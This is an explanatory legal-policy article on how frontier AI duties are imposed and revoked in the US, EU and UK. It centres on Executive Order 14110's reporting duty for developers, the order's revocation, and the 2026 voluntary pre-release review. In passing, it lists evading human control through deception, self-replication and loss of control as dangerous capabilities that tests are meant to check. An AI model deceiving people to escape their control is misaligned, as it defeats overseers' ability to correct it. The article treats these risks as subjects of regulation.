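# Statute, executive order or agency rule as the legal vehicle for frontier AI obligations

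## How a legal obligation is made and unmade in the United States, the EU and the UK

Frontier AI regulation is the legal duties that governments place on developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually identify these models by the amount of computation used to train them, the developer's revenue, or what the models can do in tests. A developer may have to publish a safety plan, report accidents, or give officials its safety test results.

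Each duty needs a vehicle, the type of legal instrument that imposes it. A legislature can pass a statute. A US president can sign an executive order, a written direction to federal agencies. An agency can issue a rule for a whole class of companies, or an order to one named company. Officials can also publish guidance, which explains how they read or will apply the law but creates no new duty.

The vehicle determines how much work it takes to impose a duty and how much it takes to remove it. Suppose the US government wants developers to report their safety test results. Its options look like this:

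| Vehicle | Creating the duty | Cancelling the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Both houses of Congress pass a bill and the president signs it, or two thirds of each house override a veto | Congress passes a repeal by the same route, or a court finds the statute unconstitutional |
| Executive order | The president signs an order that rests on an existing legal power, and an agency demands the reports | A president signs another order, Congress legislates, or a court stops the agency |
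| Agency rule | An agency proposes the rule, takes comments, answers them and publishes a final text | The agency goes through the same steps again, Congress disapproves the rule, or a court sets it aside |
| Individual order | An agency sends a demand to one developer, under a statute that allows such demands | The agency withdraws the demand, or a court sets it aside |
| Guidance | An agency publishes a document that asks for the results | The agency withdraws the document |

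A statute is the hardest vehicle to create and to cancel because most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. By contrast, an order to an individual company can go out in a day. For instance, Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order a company to file a special report answering the agency's questions. Such an order binds only the company that receives it.

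### Executive orders and private companies

An executive order cannot by itself bind a private company. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, a guide written for Congress, explains that a president's directive has legal effect only if it draws on the president's constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to avoid the effects of a strike. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court held the order unconstitutional. No statute allowed the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected that remedy for labour disputes five years earlier.

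Courts now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence in *Youngstown* than on the majority opinion. Jackson sorted presidential actions into three groups. A president's power is greatest when he acts with the authorisation of Congress. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", and the result depends heavily on circumstances. His power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress, and Jackson put the steel seizure in this group.

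A president who wants safety test results needs a statute that already lets the government demand them. One well-known delegation, the Defense Production Act of 1950, allows the president to put defence contracts ahead of other work and to allocate materials, services and facilities. President Trump used it in April 2020 to keep meat plants running during the pandemic. A president can also use government purchasing, by telling agencies what to demand of their contractors, but this power has limits too. In 1996 a federal appeals court struck down an order that barred federal contracts with employers who permanently replaced lawful strikers.

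Executive orders are attractive because they can be issued quickly. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 law on how agencies act, does not apply to the president directly, so an order needs no public comment. By custom, the White House budget office circulates a draft to agencies and the Justice Department checks its legality, but presidents have skipped these steps without legal consequence. Challengers usually sue the agency that carries out the order.

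Revocation is just as quick. Richards traces a requirement that federal contractors post a notice telling workers they need not join a union. George H. W. Bush imposed it in April 1992, Bill Clinton revoked it in February 1993, George W. Bush reinstated it in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in January 2009. Congress can end such a cycle by writing the order into a statute.

### Agency rules and the notice-and-comment procedure

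A rule takes longer because the APA requires several steps, which *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes. The agency publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and names the legal authority behind it. Anyone interested may send written comments, which the agency must consider. The agency then publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose, and generally waits at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. For a major rule, roughly one with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more, the usual wait is 60 days. Agencies do not always wait this long. The Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2026), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found inconsistent effective dates in 119 of 462 major rules from the Biden years.

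Notice and comment is not required in four cases. Guidance and internal agency rules are exempt because they do not bind the public. Congress can write an exemption into a particular statute. Rules on military or foreign affairs, government contracts and a few similar subjects are also exempt. Finally, an agency can skip the procedure for "good cause" if it finds that following it would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Courts read the good-cause exception narrowly. They accept it most readily where delay would threaten public health or safety, and they expect the agency's record to contain evidence of the threat.

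Agencies that claim good cause often issue an interim final rule, which binds at once and invites comments afterwards. It can be challenged in court from the start, as the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program notes in *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026). GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), which reviewed rules from January 2013 to January 2025, found that agencies cited good cause for about 71% of major interim final rules. They asked for comments on 99% of the interim rules in the review and received some on 94%. But many interim rules are never finalized. The Congressional Research Service cites an analysis by the American Action Forum, a think tank, which found that agencies never issued a final version of 69% of interim final rules from the Obama administration, or 82% of those from the first Trump administration. An interim reporting duty for AI developers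 could easily become permanent in the same way.

A U.S. agency must follow the same procedure to repeal a rule as to make one, and it must give reasons, which courts will check. In 1981 the federal highway safety agency cancelled a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The U.S. Supreme Court found the cancellation unlawful in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) because the agency had doubts about the belts but had never explained why it did not simply require airbags. Under *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), an agency that changes policy must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it, but need not prove that the new policy is better than the old one. It must explain in more detail if the new policy contradicts earlier factual findings or upsets serious reliance on the old one. The Court restated this test in April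 2025, in a case about flavoured e-cigarettes.

A new administration therefore cannot drop a rule imposing the reporting duty merely because it dislikes the rule. It has to explain why the government no longer needs the test results. In April 2025, President Trump tried to shorten the process by directing agencies to invoke good cause when repealing rules they considered unlawful. The courts ultimately decide whether good cause exists.

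### The Congressional Review Act

Congress can cancel a rule more quickly than the agency can. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, agencies submit new rules to Congress, which can cancel them by a joint resolution that the president signs. The Senate needs only a simple majority if it votes within 60 legislative days. If Congress adjourns before that period ends, the period starts again in the next session. A new Congress can therefore cancel rules from the last months of the previous administration, which in 2024 meant rules from August 16 onward. Once a rule is cancelled, the agency may not issue another that is "substantially the same" unless Congress specifically authorises it. Courts have barely begun to define that phrase, though one federal appeals court has read it narrowly.

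Presidents signed only one disapproval resolution under the Congressional Review Act in the two decades before 2017. By December 2025 the total had reached 42, according to Ballotpedia (2025). Trump signed 38 of them, including 22 in 2025.

*The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), by law professor Richard Revesz and colleagues, examines the 22 resolutions from that year. Thirteen followed the ordinary pattern. Three others cancelled permissions that let California set its own vehicle emission standards, although both GAO and the Senate's procedural adviser had concluded that these permissions were not rules. The remaining six cancelled land management plans, one of them from 2022, which GAO had classified as rules only long after they were published. On paper the act covers rules and not individual orders, but that limit did not hold in 2025.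 Revesz ran the White House office that reviews regulations under President Biden, so his praise for that office's timing of its rules is partly praise for his own work, though the legal point does not depend on it.

Supporters see the same events as democratic control. Joe Luppino-Esposito of the Pacific Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, says in *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law* (Brugger, 2026) that wide use of the act keeps agencies answerable to elected lawmakers. That is a reasonable argument about who should decide, but it does little to help a company that has to plan around the result.

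### Old statutes and new subjects

Congress wrote most of the statutes that agencies could use for AI long before large models existed. Judges decide whether those statutes cover AI, and three lines of cases have made them less willing to accept the government's interpretation.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended *Chevron* deference, the practice, named after a 1984 case, under which courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now use their own independent judgment, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024). *Supreme Court Overrules Chevron*, a summary of the ruling printed by Tax Notes, notes that the best reading of a statute may still be that Congress left a matter to the agency's discretion. A statute that expressly let an agency decide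 which technologies must report would give it that kind of discretion.

Under the major questions doctrine, a measure of great economic and political weight in practice needs stronger statutory support than an ordinary rule. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected a plan to move power generation away from coal under a seldom-used part of the Clean Air Act, holding that a step of that size required "clear congressional authorization."

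In February 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 does not authorise tariffs (*Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, 2026). The act allows a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat to "regulate" imports, and Trump had used it to impose tariffs on nearly every trading partner. The Court reasoned that the power to regulate does not normally include the power to tax, and that no earlier president had used the act in this way. Chief Justice Roberts added that the major questions doctrine has no exception for emergencies or foreign affairs, but only two other justices joined that part of his opinion.

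Ronald Levin, a professor of administrative law, argues in The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) that the major questions doctrine may matter less from now on. Justice Kagan and two colleagues reached the same result without it, and Justice Barrett now describes it as ordinary statutory interpretation. Levin may well be right, but a weaker doctrine would not much help anyone who wants to stretch an old statute, since the tariffs failed both with the doctrine and without it.

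These cases threaten some AI duties more than others. Reporting test results is a small burden for a developer, and many agencies already have powers to collect information. A requirement to obtain a licence before releasing a model would be much more like the tariffs if it were based on a statute about emergencies or defence supplies.

### Presidential control of the agencies

Congress used to be able to keep rulemaking at some distance from the White House by giving the power to a commission whose members the president could remove only for cause. The Supreme Court approved this design for the FTC in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners without alleging misconduct, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled against her six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled what was left of *Humphrey's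 Executor*. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, and that officers who use it must be removable at will. Making binding rules, deciding cases and suing companies all count as executive power.

The ruling covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service, in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), expects it to reach dozens of similar commissions. The Federal Reserve is the exception. On the same day, the Court upheld its governors' protection from removal because of the bank's distinct history. Justice Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the Court had not explained why only agencies that influence monetary policy should escape the rule.

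An independent commission for frontier AI, with power to make and enforce rules, would now almost certainly answer to the president. Congress could still slow the commission down by requiring a minimum number of sitting members before it can act, or a supermajority vote that needs support from the minority party, as the Congressional Research Service suggests. Either requirement would also make it harder for the commission to respond to a new danger. The APA's procedures still apply after the ruling, so a president who controls a commission must still go through notice and comment to change a rule.

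### The European Union

The EU's main legal vehicle is the regulation, which functions like a statute. The EU has no equivalent of an executive order that a single officeholder can sign and revoke. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a regulation, and the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, must both agree to it. Negotiations often take well over a year. Under Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), a regulation binds companies directly in every member state. Repeal follows the same procedure, and since the Commission normally has to make the first proposal, a new majority in Parliament cannot start a repeal alone.

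A regulation can leave later decisions to the Commission in two ways. The first is a delegated act under Article 290 TFEU, which amends or supplements "non-essential" parts of the law. The regulation must define the aims, content, scope and duration of the power. Either Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act within a set period, often two or three months, and the regulation can also let either of them revoke the power. The Court of Justice has held that political choices that belong to the legislature are essential. The Commission could therefore adjust a technical threshold for the reporting duty if the regulation allowed it, but it could not create the duty.

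Article 291 TFEU covers implementing acts, which set uniform conditions for applying a law, such as the form in which developers submit their test results. Member states check the Commission's use of this power, usually through a committee of their representatives that votes on the draft. A qualified majority against the draft, normally 55% of the member states with 65% of the EU's population, stops the Commission from adopting it, subject to an appeal. Parliament and the Council can object that a draft exceeds the Commission's powers, but they cannot veto it. In urgent cases, if the underlying law allows, the Commission can adopt an implementing act at once and consult the committee afterwards. Such an act normally lasts no more than six months, a limit that American interim final rules lack.

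The Commission can also address a binding decision to one company where a regulation gives it that power. Its guidelines do not bind companies, but they can limit the Commission's freedom to depart from them without a reason. Only the Court of Justice can settle what the law means. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, provides for delegated acts, implementing acts and guidelines.

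### The United Kingdom

In the UK a reporting duty would need an Act of Parliament or a power that an existing Act gives ministers. The Crown has been unable to change the general law by announcement since the *Case of Proclamations* in 1610. A bill becomes an Act when the House of Commons and the House of Lords pass it and the monarch gives assent. This usually takes months, but a government with a secure majority can move quickly. The Coronavirus Act 2020 became law six days after its introduction. The Lords can delay most bills by about a year. Courts cannot strike down an Act, but the next Parliament can repeal it by simple majority.

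UK ministers use statutory instruments to fill in the details of an Act. Under the negative procedure, an instrument stands unless either House votes against it, normally within 40 days. Under the affirmative procedure, both Houses must approve it. Parliament can rarely amend an instrument and almost never rejects one, so much of its control depends on how widely the original Act draws the power. Courts can quash an instrument, though not an Act. In 2017 the Supreme Court quashed one that had set fees for employment tribunals, because the fees kept people from bringing claims. No general law requires public consultation on instruments, though many Acts do.

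A department can issue non-statutory guidance without an Act or a vote. It can ask developers for test results, but the developers can decline. The department can withdraw the request at any time, although a court may hold officials to a clear promise they made about their own conduct.

### Four yardsticks

Four measures make it possible to compare vehicles across these systems.

- Speed is the time from the first public proposal to a duty that binds and that officials can enforce. An executive order may take effect on signature, but if it merely tells an agency to write a rule, the clock runs until the rule binds.
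- Durability is how long a duty stays in force and officials apply it in practice, through changes of government and of technology.
- Legitimacy is how far a duty rests on clear legal authority, elected approval, public participation, published reasons and review by courts.
- Vulnerability to reversal concerns who can undo a duty, by what act, how quickly and at what cost.

Legitimacy and ease of revocation are separate from durability, because neither reliably predicts how long a duty will last. Executive Order 12866, which Clinton signed in 1993, still governs White House review of new regulations, although every president since could have revoked it with a signature. By contrast, five of the rules that Congress cancelled in 2025 lasted only months, although courts had ordered agencies to finish them by a deadline. Those rules also had legal authority and had gone through public comment.

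An agency can also stop enforcing a duty without repealing it. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce its AI Diffusion Rule, an export control issued that January, but it did not formally rescind the rule. American courts seldom review an agency's decision not to enforce, but companies cannot count on that decision lasting. According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA's Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025), the Supreme Court held in the e-cigarette case that a belief about how an agency will use its enforcement discretion is not a "serious reliance interest". A developer that stopped preparing its test reports because the agency wasn't asking for them would therefore have a weak case if the agency began asking again.

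## Executive Order 14110 and its reporting duty, 2023 to 2025

The first federal reporting duty for frontier AI developers in the United States grew out of voluntary commitments that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made to the White House in July 2023. Among other things, the companies promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities before release, share information about risks, and protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that determine how a model responds). The commitments were not law, and the White House could not penalise a company for breaking them.

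On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). Most of the order concerned other subjects, such as civil rights, workers and the government's own use of AI. Section 4.2 contained the duty on frontier developers. *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (Roll Call, 2023) says the order "codifies" the July commitments, but section 4.2 made only part of them binding. It required companies to report the results of their safety tests but did not expressly require them to run any, and it gave officials no power to stop a release.

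### Who had to report, and what

Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to start requiring reports within 90 days. The requirement applied to companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or had shown an intent to develop one, and to anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster.

The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data and usable for many purposes, that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The definition also covered models that someone could easily modify to do these things, and it applied even if the developer had added safeguards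 against them.

Developers had to tell the government about:

- their current and planned training activities, and how they protected training against physical and cyber threats
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done in response

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had 270 days to write guidance on red-team testing. Until the guidance was ready, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Owners of computing clusters had to report only each cluster's existence, location and computing power.

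A developer cannot know before training whether a model will be able to help someone build a weapon, so the order used computation as a rough substitute. Commerce could set its own technical conditions and update them. Until it did, the duty applied to:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10^23 operations
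- any cluster in a single data centre with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second

The cluster threshold covered facilities that could train a reportable model in roughly a month. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would need a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for general models. Real training never reaches the theoretical maximum speed, and at 40% of it the same run would take about 29 days.

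In September 2024 Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded these thresholds, and said that 10^26 operations was more than the training compute of "all or virtually all models in use". Reports on general-purpose models would therefore mostly have covered companies' plans.

Another part of section 4.2 dealt with a duty for American cloud companies whose foreign customers trained large models. Biden based that duty on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute at issue in the 2026 tariff case, and told Commerce to propose regulations. But he told Commerce simply to "require" the reports from developers, which allowed the department to act against them without writing a rule first.

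### The January 2024 survey

Commerce met the deadline on January 26, 2024, 88 days after Biden signed the order, when its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Three days later, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (White House, 2024) stated that agencies had used the Defense Production Act to "compel" developers to report. By September, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, the department had initial responses from major developers and computing providers.

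Section 4.2 required companies to report test results but set no safety standard that a model had to meet before release. A company that reported alarming results had met its obligation and could release the model the next day. Officials described the duty as stronger than it was. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, said in an interview published by Carrier Management (2024) that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" and that companies needed to "meet that bar".

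The survey was very fast, but nobody outside the government and the companies had a chance to comment on the questions. Months later, Commerce had still not published details of what the survey required, as the Institute for Law & AI noted in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. The public could not see the answers either, because they were confidential under the Defense Production Act.

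### The argument over the Defense Production Act

Biden relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act to bind private companies. That section lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as he finds necessary or appropriate to administer the act. It expressly covers information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. President Obama delegated the power to Commerce in 2012 through Executive Order 13603, and Commerce passed it on to BIS, which uses it to survey industries that matter to defence.

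BIS set out its reasoning in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024). Makers of military equipment, intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already use AI models, so BIS treats the models as part of the industrial base. It argues that the government therefore needs to know who can build them, whether they work reliably, and whether an enemy could steal or disable them. The government also needs to know what an enemy could do with them, so that it can decide which defences to pay for. BIS relies on this last need to bring tests for biological weapons knowledge under a law about defence production.

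Attorneys general from 20 states, led by Sean Reyes of Utah, objected in a letter to the Commerce Department that the Defense Production Act allows the government to promote production, "not to gatekeep and regulate emerging technologies", according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Letter for the Record AFPF on the Defense Production Act* (2024). Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, said in Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024) that there was no national emergency on AI. At a House hearing in March 2024, the policy analyst Adam Thierer agreed with a Republican member that Congress would be better suited to regulate AI, and called the order "pretty excessive overreach", according to the House Oversight Committee's *Broad and Overreaching Reporting Requirements in the White House AI EO*.

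Mehra (2025) develops the objection most fully in *Executive Orders on AI*, a policy brief for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre. Mehra accepts that section 705 is broad but points out that information collected under it must serve the administration of the act, whose purpose is to keep critical goods available for national defence. Presidents have used the act to prioritise military contracts, speed up the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, fund synthetic fuels and obtain ventilators. Each time, the country needed more of a physical good. AI was not in short supply, and Mehra argues that the order's real purpose was to collect information for future regulation. Mehra adds that a court might apply the major questions doctrine, because compliance could be costly and delay products.

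Some of these objections are weak. The act's policy statement covers defence needs "during peacetime", so the president does not have to show an emergency. The order used section 705 to collect information, which is what the section authorises. The gatekeeping objection would matter if Biden had required a licence. The Institute for Law & AI considers both objections "legally dubious" and notes that BIS had surveyed the AI industry in 1994.

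Mehra's argument about purpose is better, but it relies on the wrong part of the order. The brief criticises the reporting duty for pursuing vague aims such as ethical development, content labelling and the prevention of bias, which come from the order's opening statements of policy. Section 4.2 refers to national defence and critical infrastructure, and most of the tests it lists concern weapons, hacking and loss of control. The cost argument is also hard to reconcile with BIS's estimate that the later reporting rule would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year, the work of two or three full-time employees. Even several times that many hours would be a small burden for companies of this size. Mehra also accepts that courts would probably defer to an order that made AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries, so the disagreement is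 partly about how Biden drafted his order.

A more serious difficulty is that the duty had no end date. Earlier surveys under section 705 described an industry at one moment, but Biden wanted reports "on an ongoing basis". The Institute for Law & AI calls this unusual and cites President George H. W. Bush, who said when Congress renewed the act in 1992 that peacetime collection of industrial data would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" who own and work in businesses. His remark has no legal force, and the quoted text of section 705 does not limit how often the government may ask. It leaves that to the president's discretion, and courts still respect such express delegations after *Loper Bright*. The single survey was probably lawful. The legal case for permanent reporting was good but untested, since no developer had sued by the summer of 2024 and no court ruled on the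 question before the order ended.

The power Biden used would not have supported much more than reporting. As Lawfare, a legal publication, pointed out in 2026, he relied on Title VII of the Defense Production Act, which covers information, and not Title I, which lets the government compel companies to put its contracts first. Another Lawfare analysis from that year judged the act unlikely to be a stable basis for mandatory vetting of models. The act is also temporary. Congress let it lapse in 1990, during the build-up to the Gulf War, and the extension in force in early 2026 ran only to September of that year.

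### The proposed rule of September 2024

On September 9, 2024, BIS released a proposed rule that would have replaced the single survey with quarterly reporting. A company would have had to email BIS if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would then have sent the company questions on the same subjects as the order. The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify one. A company with nothing more to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

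BIS also raised the network speed threshold in the cluster test from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that the machines be in one data centre. It left models trained on biological data to a separate survey. Violations would have carried the existing penalties for BIS surveys, which Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) gives as a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine would be negligible for a frontier developer, though the prospect of prison might concern its executives more.

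Comments closed on October 11, 2024, and BIS never issued a final rule. A final rule would have bound every company above the thresholds, whereas the survey bound only the companies that BIS had identified and sent it to. The rule's terms would also have been public in the Code of Federal Regulations.

The rule would also have been harder to remove. BIS cited the Defense Production Act, Obama's 2012 delegation and Executive Order 14110 as authority for it. Revoking the order would have left the other two in place, and the rule would have stayed in force until BIS repealed it through notice and comment. BIS had found in 2024 that the government needed an "ongoing assessment" of the AI industry to make defence policy, so it would have had to explain in some detail why this was no longer true.

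But that protection was already doubtful when BIS proposed the rule. Any final version would have come after August 16, 2024, so the new Congress could have cancelled it under the Congressional Review Act. If it had, BIS could not have issued much the same rule again without new legislation, so for anyone who wanted a later president to restore reporting, a rule finished in December 2024 could have been worse than no rule.

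### Revocation

President Trump had promised during his campaign to repeal the order, and he did so on January 20, 2025, his first day in office and 448 days after Biden signed it. Executive Order 14148 (Federal Register, 2025) revoked 78 orders and memoranda, including this one, by the count in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. The introduction to Executive Order 14148 criticised diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy. It gave no reason specific to AI, and the law did not require one.

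Trump gave his reasons three days later in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order described existing AI policies as barriers to innovation and made "global AI dominance" the aim of federal policy. Trump told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy, or propose to do so. Where the law did not allow them to finish at once, they had to grant every available exemption in the meantime. Trump also gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan, which appeared in July 2025 with more than 90 proposed federal actions, according to Paul Hastings' *White House Releases AI Action Plan*.

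The parts of Biden's programme fared very differently:

| Measure | Basis apart from Executive Order 14110 | After January 20, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting by developers and cluster owners | Defense Production Act, through a survey | Lapsed |
| Quarterly reporting rule | Defense Production Act, but only as a proposal | Never made final |
| Budget office memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI | Statutes on federal AI use | Replaced in April 2025 |
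| Agencies' inventories of their own AI systems | Advancing American AI Act | Continued |
| National security memorandum on AI, October 2024 | The president's authority over security agencies | Not on the revocation list, but placed under review |
| Testing institute at NIST | A decision by the Commerce Department | Renamed in June 2025 |
| Testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Consent of the companies | Continued |

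The order required reports from developers and inventories of federal agencies' own uses of AI. The CIO Council's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) shows that a statute, the Advancing American AI Act, also required the inventories, so agencies still had to produce them after the order was revoked. Section 705, the statute behind the developers' reports, allows the government to ask developers for information but does not require it to do so.

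Commerce announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it within NIST, where it took on much of the testing work that Biden had assigned. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and put more emphasis on national security and competitiveness. In September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI said they were still working with it on the security of their models.

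Revocation could not cancel these agreements because they had never depended on the order. Their weakness is that participation was voluntary. The Congressional Research Service observes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer. Even so, they let the government test models directly, whereas section 4.2 let it read only the companies' accounts. In a June 2026 order, Trump returned to voluntary government access to models before release.

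### Whether an earlier rule would have saved the duty

An earlier start on the reporting rule would have helped only if Commerce had also worked much faster than it did on a closely related rule. BIS released its proposal 315 days after Biden signed the order, although section 4.2 had already dictated the main content. If BIS had proposed the rule in January 2024, alongside the survey, it might have finished before August 16 and kept the rule out of reach of the Congressional Review Act. But Commerce proposed its rule for cloud companies that same month and still had not finished it when Biden left office a year later.

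Even if BIS had completed the rule in time, the new administration would have wanted to remove it. Under Executive Order 14179, BIS would have granted exemptions and begun a repeal. It could also have announced that it would not enforce the rule, as Commerce did with the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025. The duty would probably have remained law for another year or more, and a court might have found fault with the repeal. It is much less likely that BIS would have kept collecting useful reports, because the detailed answers depended on BIS sending out questions and reading the replies.

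The duty left little behind because the rule came late, and it ended in a day because it rested on an executive order. Neither the order nor its revocation changed the underlying power, so on January 21, 2025, BIS could still have sent developers the same survey under section 705 and the 2012 delegation. Trump kept that delegation and adjusted it in March 2026, as Covington's *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026) describes. The reports stopped because the new administration did not want to ask for them, and only a statute requiring them could have removed that choice.

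## Executive Order 14409 and voluntary pre-release review, 2026

President Trump returned to the testing of frontier models after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its new model, Mythos, had exceptional hacking abilities. His staff drafted an executive order on government access to such models before release. On May 21 Trump called off a planned signing, reportedly because he found the text too regulatory. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), infighting over how restrictive and mandatory to make the programme delayed the order for weeks.

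The draft reportedly gave the government up to 90 days with each model. The version Trump signed on June 2 cut this to 30 days and otherwise changed little. The signed order, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a voluntary review and places no duty on developers.

### What the order provides

Section 3 gave federal agencies 60 days, until August 1, to create the review. Under section 3(a), they had to build a classified set of tests for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, makes that decision after consulting White House advisers and the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that this power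 went to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The wording leaves it somewhat unclear whether the director only sets the threshold or also decides which models meet it. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) assumes that the NSA decides on individual models.

Trump's order identifies models by testing them, whereas Biden's used training compute. A model trained with little compute could therefore qualify if it was very good at hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify unless it also had advanced cyber capabilities.

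Section 3(b) describes what a developer can do under the voluntary framework:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access to help protect critical infrastructure

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, although Fortune (2026) describes them as a period before broader release. If a developer planned to give a model to banks and power companies on October 1, the government could have it from September 1. The order sets no minimum for the government's access, so a developer could offer five days. It also does not fix how long the partners have the model before the public does.

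Section 3(c) adds that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The administration gave up little with this concession because, as the law and policy journal Just Security notes, the order invokes no statute that could support such a requirement.

Section 3(c) also does not stop agencies from using powers they already have under other laws, and section 5(a) expressly preserves those powers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export control law to restrict two Anthropic models.

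No one can enforce the review in court. The government cannot use the order to sue a developer that declines, because participation under section 3 is voluntary. Section 5(c), a standard clause in executive orders, states that the order creates no right enforceable against the United States, its officials or anyone else. A developer therefore could not sue under the order if the NSA kept its model for 40 days or mishandled its trade secrets, although a signed agreement or another law might give it a claim. An outside group also could not use the order to force officials to carry out a review.

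The order gives firm instructions to federal agencies, most of which had to improve their own cyber defences. The Treasury also had to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators can coordinate the search for software flaws and the release of fixes. Companies join the clearinghouse by choice too. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget.

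### An unpublished framework

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. On August 4, officials went through the framework with companies including Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, according to Forlini (2026), *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

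The White House had no plans to publish the framework, even though the order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework itself. One official told Axios that even if something is unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, found the framework still unpublished on October 13, and no public version is known as of early December 2026.

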